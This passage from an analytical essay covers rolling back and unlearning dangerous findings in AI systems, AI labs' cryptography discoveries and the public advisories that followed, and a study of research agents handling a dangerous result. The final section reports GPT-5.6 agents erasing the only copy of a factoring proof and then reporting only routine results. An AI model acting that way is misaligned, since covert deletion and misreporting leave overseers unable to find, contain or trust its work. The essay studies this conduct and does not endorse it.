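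In *When Unlearning Fails*, Ding, Huang and Dong (2026) measured how much deleted behaviour returns in robots that learn from their own successful attempts. Five simulated sites trained a shared model, used it to collect new attempts, and trained it on those. After five rounds, the researchers deleted some of the data and followed the system for eight more rounds. The table shows the average amount of deleted behaviour that returned, where 0 means none and 1 means all.

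| What the researchers deleted | Retrained on all remaining data | Never saw the deleted data or attempts they had influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Selected attempts | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| One site's data | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| One task | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A larger model showed the same pattern. In the smaller one, keeping just 20% of the influenced attempts restored the deleted task almost completely (0.99). The 0.62 in the table is probably due to re-derivation, because other demonstrations of the same tasks were still in the data. A robot's attempt copies the deleted behaviour more directly than a laboratory experiment copies the result that prompted it, so the figures may not carry over to H. But they show that perfect retraining on the remaining data can leave the deleted behaviour almost intact.

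### What a rollback has to leave out

In the earlier case where the laboratory ran one follow-up test and got a positive result, the system also generated synthetic examples between the two experiments. In these examples, the second defence fails 44% of the time. The operator then restored the weights from before E and replayed the later data.

| Left out of the replay | H | A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.73 |
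| E and the synthetic examples | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| E and the follow-up test | up to 0.49 | up to 0.44 |
| E, the follow-up test and the synthetic examples | 0.05 | 0.135 |

As before, the 0.34 for H rises to 0.83 if the system also considers why the laboratory ran the test. The upper values in the third row apply if training fits the synthetic examples exactly and no real data about the second defence conflict with them. Both beliefs return to their starting values only in the last row.

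The operator also needs a state saved before the experiment, and has to delete every later one. Researchers may act on a result weeks before anyone enters it in the dataset, and a state saved in between would already contain their follow-ups. *Memory Undone* (2026) points out that, for data systems in general, deletion has to reach copies, caches and derived products. For the Scientist AI, these would include the Explainer and any narrower models built from its synthetic data.

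Finding everything that depends on E is harder. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that records which notes and summaries an AI agent built from which memories. When someone deletes a memory, the method also deletes any note or summary that has no other source, much as truth maintenance does. A summary based on both E and an independent report would stay, so somebody would need to rewrite it from the independent report alone.

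Ding and colleagues tried to estimate which attempts the deleted data had influenced, but their score ranked them barely better than chance. Their method still worked because it set aside nearly everything collected after the deleted data entered training. The same rule would be safest for H, but it would also set aside the most data.

### What a rollback costs

Dropping everything since experiment E also removes knowledge unrelated to H. In Ding and colleagues' work, the robots' success rate on their remaining tasks was up to 16 percentage points lower than after ordinary retraining. If a laboratory has added 2,000 records since E and only 40 depend on it, good notes on what prompted each experiment could allow the laboratory to keep the other 1,960. Those notes would have to stay outside the training data, because a note such as "prompted by E" would point to H.

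Defensive knowledge is harder to save. Suppose the laboratory used H to develop a repair that protects the first defence, and the record of the repair is 12 times as likely if H is true as if it is false. Restoring only that record raises the probability of H from 0.05 to about 0.39. A shorter instruction to apply the repair, without the reason, might be only three times as likely if H is true, and would raise the probability to about 0.14. The operator can accept this remaining evidence for H, keep the repair in the restricted database, or lose it. Roland and colleagues describe the same conflict in biology, where the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to make weapons.

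A rollback doesn't change what the researchers know. If they remember H, they will probably keep choosing experiments because of it, and the results can bring the finding back into a clean system. The operator would have to keep reviewing new results for as long as people who know about H supply the data.

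## What has happened when AI systems reached dangerous findings

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

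The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce that they had removed anything from a model.

This resembles holding a result outside the model, and it may be enough if the finding never entered any weights. Asking a model questions does not normally change its weights, so the finding may exist only in transcripts, reports and people's memories. But a model that found a weakness once could probably find it again, which is a good reason to guard its weights even if they contain no trace of the finding. Training a later model on the transcripts could put the finding into that model's weights. Neither company has disclosed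 whether it did this, and no public report measures what stayed in any model's weights.

### What separate discovery shows

Learning H took an experiment. A mathematical weakness in a published encryption method follows from the method's definition, so people can in principle work it out without an experiment, and a trace in a model's weights would only save them the search.

Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that more than one laboratory can do the search. The companies have not said whether they found the same weakness. If they did, deleting the finding at one company would have left it at the other, and this would be a real case of re-derivation, with no trace passing between them. If they found different weaknesses, nobody has yet shown that either can be found twice, though it would be a worrying sign that there are many to find. The two companies' models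 probably learned from much of the same published mathematics, which makes them more likely to find the same weakness.

The time gained by deleting a finding would depend on how soon others would discover it. If five other laboratories each had a 5% chance of finding the weakness in any month, independently of one another, the chance that none of them found it within six months would be $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate from outside because the companies are withholding their discovery dates. A gap of two weeks between the discoveries would suggest that secrecy gains very little time, while a gap of six months would be more encouraging.

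By early December the knowledge had also spread beyond the two companies. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who confirmed he had been briefed on "something" and called it "a big deal". Tsai also quotes a news report in which British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery. Some of those briefed may not know the method, but a company could no longer erase the finding by cleaning its own systems.

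### What public advice gives away

People who rely on a weak system need to replace it, but won't unless somebody warns them. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly. The same day, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

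The agencies openly stated that weaknesses exist, but the urgency of their warning would have been a clue even if they had not. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti calls such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". Similarly, in the earlier example, the laboratory's decision to run a follow-up test was evidence for H, whatever the test showed.

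The agencies did not say which systems were affected, but outsiders began to work it out within hours. The most detailed attempt was *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026). He reasoned that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, because AI companies had made the discoveries and nobody had mentioned progress in building quantum computers. The NSA had also told operators which encryption methods to look for in their systems. It listed the smaller elliptic curves, a group of methods used across the web, but still accepted the larger curves and RSA, the other main method, as a stopgap. Valsorda concluded that the smaller curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

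Ryan Hurst, who has worked on such migrations, read the same list with less confidence. He points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that the NSA's 2025 guidance already specified the larger curves and RSA with long keys. The new advice would therefore include them with or without an attack on the smaller curves.

How much the NSA's list reveals about the smaller curves depends on how likely the agency would be to publish it if they were not the weak system. Suppose a reader initially gives the smaller curves a 25% chance of being the weak system, and thinks the NSA would publish this list with probability 0.95 if they are. If the reader puts the probability of publication at 0.1 otherwise, then by Bayes' rule, seeing the list raises the 25% to 76%. If the reader knows about the older guidance and puts that probability at 0.8, the 25% rises only to 28%.

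Another of Valsorda's clues is harder to explain as habit. The NSA gave instructions for a hybrid method that combines old and new cryptography, which according to Valsorda went against all its previous recommendations. This change is better evidence than a repeated policy would be, but it mainly suggests that the NSA is in a hurry, since the hybrid is the most widely available replacement. It gives little indication of which old system is weak.

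Other public remarks differed. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected several more. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one widely used curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use differently from most people. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice. Some of these people may know the finding, and others may only be repeating inferences from the same advisory, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than it seems.

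In a statement on 5 December, the companies then said that the weaknesses were mathematical, which rules out ordinary software bugs, and that they did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They also confirmed that the discoveries were unrelated to lattice research that Anthropic had published days earlier, a question Hurst had left open. Users needed this reassurance, because otherwise they might have hesitated to adopt the new standards, but an attacker could also use it to rule out systems to search.

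None of this reveals the method, so in the terms used for H, the public has most of the bare conclusion but none of the detail. Someone who needs a finished attack gains little, but a laboratory whose model is strong in mathematics may mainly need to know where to point it. If the hint doubled each laboratory's monthly chance of finding the weakness in the earlier example from 5% to 10%, the chance that it would stay unfound for six months would fall from 21% to 4%.

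Broad advice can protect people while revealing less. Governments had recommended moving to post-quantum cryptography for years because of quantum computers, so a call to move faster is consistent with a weakness in any of the older systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the NSA's advice by pointing to its own 2025 timetable, under which organisations should finish the most important work by the start of 2031. The US standards agency NIST didn't name any algorithms either, and announced only that it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older standards.

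According to Soghoian, people given only a vague warning may rush to replace everything at once, which can take important systems down. A precise warning would let them start with the weakest system, but it would also tell attackers which system that is. An operator who withheld H while telling people to repair the first defence would face the same choice.

### A finding published with its consequences

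Anthropic handled the lattice results differently. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and much post-quantum cryptography depends on lattice problems being hard to solve. The company shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November 2026 and published them on 30 November. The same day, those cryptographers and others published an evaluation as the Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG.

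Some lattices have extra algebraic structure, which makes the cryptography more efficient but may give an attacker more to exploit. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) separates the consequences for structured and unstructured lattices. Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems, which makes some structured systems weaker in theory than previously believed. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on the mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on either kind of system. Other results in its papers strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

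The algorithm's running time shows why the first change is smaller than it sounds. Leaving out less important factors, CIRG gives it as

$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

Here $n$ is the size of each structured component, $k$ is the number of components, and $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in $k$. With $k$ fixed, the attack's running time grows much more slowly than an exponential as $n$ increases. But the NIST standards keep $n$ at 256 and increase security by raising $k$, so they do not scale in the way that most favors the attack. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, vastly more than the best known attacks need.

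CIRG still expects others to improve the attack soon. It advises continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing high security levels, and designing systems so operators can quickly replace a method that fails. It also wants standards bodies to approve methods based on more varied mathematics. People can revise these linked beliefs and decisions in public because they know what was found.

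A footnote to CIRG's assessment gives another example of spread. OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain basic logic problems. That refutation, which did not concern lattices, has since led to new attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. Anyone who wanted to keep those attacks from being found would have needed to notice the connection and hold back a major result in theoretical computer science as well.

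Failed attacks are also informative if people know how hard the laboratory tried. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden weakness. If a laboratory's search had a 50% chance of finding an existing weakness, its failure lowers that estimate to about 5%. If the search had only a 5% chance of finding one, the estimate falls to about 9.5%. CIRG therefore asks AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they put into each.

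Before the companies' joint statement, Valsorda similarly inferred that AI laboratories were studying the new standards and that the best attack they had found was purely theoretical. The inference was shaky while other findings remained secret, because a laboratory might publish a harmless result and withhold a serious one. The companies later said that the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect those standards, which gives the inference more support, though outsiders cannot verify this.

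### Models that delete a finding themselves

In the cryptography cases, people decided what to do with the findings. In *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested what models do when they have to decide. They compare this decision with the one made by the physicist Leo Szilard, who worked out in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and filed a secret patent to keep the idea from spreading.

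Each model was told that it was an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. It was also told that it had to report to an organisation, that the report was the only message it could send, and that such reports often leaked to the military. The prompt listed one main finding and two or three others from the same field (mathematics, biology or physics), but never described a finding as dangerous. In one case, the model was told only that it had proved a fast way to factor large numbers, and had to recognise for itself that this would break much of today's encryption.

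The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of episodes, it both deleted the result and didn't report the finding. If the two figures cover the same episodes, it kept the result but didn't report the finding in about 36%. The other models rarely deleted the result, and they always reported the deletion when they did.

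In one mathematics episode, an agent erased the only copy of the factoring proof and then reported just the routine results. In another, GPT-5.6 reported the factoring result and recommended treating it as a top priority, so its behaviour varied. The warning about leaks to the military may have encouraged the models to keep quiet. The rates apply to this scenario and could be quite different in a laboratory where the report goes to a trusted safety team.

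Silent deletion could make containment harder, because an operator who never hears of a finding can't look for other copies, follow-up experiments or synthetic data that depend on it. If the deletion is reported, the operator knows there is something to look for, but in this scenario the report may leak and outsiders would then know too. The Scientist AI should not face this choice, because it is designed to pursue no goals, but an agent working alongside it might.

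GPT-5.6 deleted a file without reporting what was in it 57% of the time. The finding was in the model's prompt, and no model was trained on it in the experiment. Even within the story, deleting the file might not remove the finding for good, because another copy of the agent that discovered it might discover it again. If developers had already trained a model on the proof, deleting the file would not change that model's weights or remove any linked beliefs and shortcuts it had learned from the proof.
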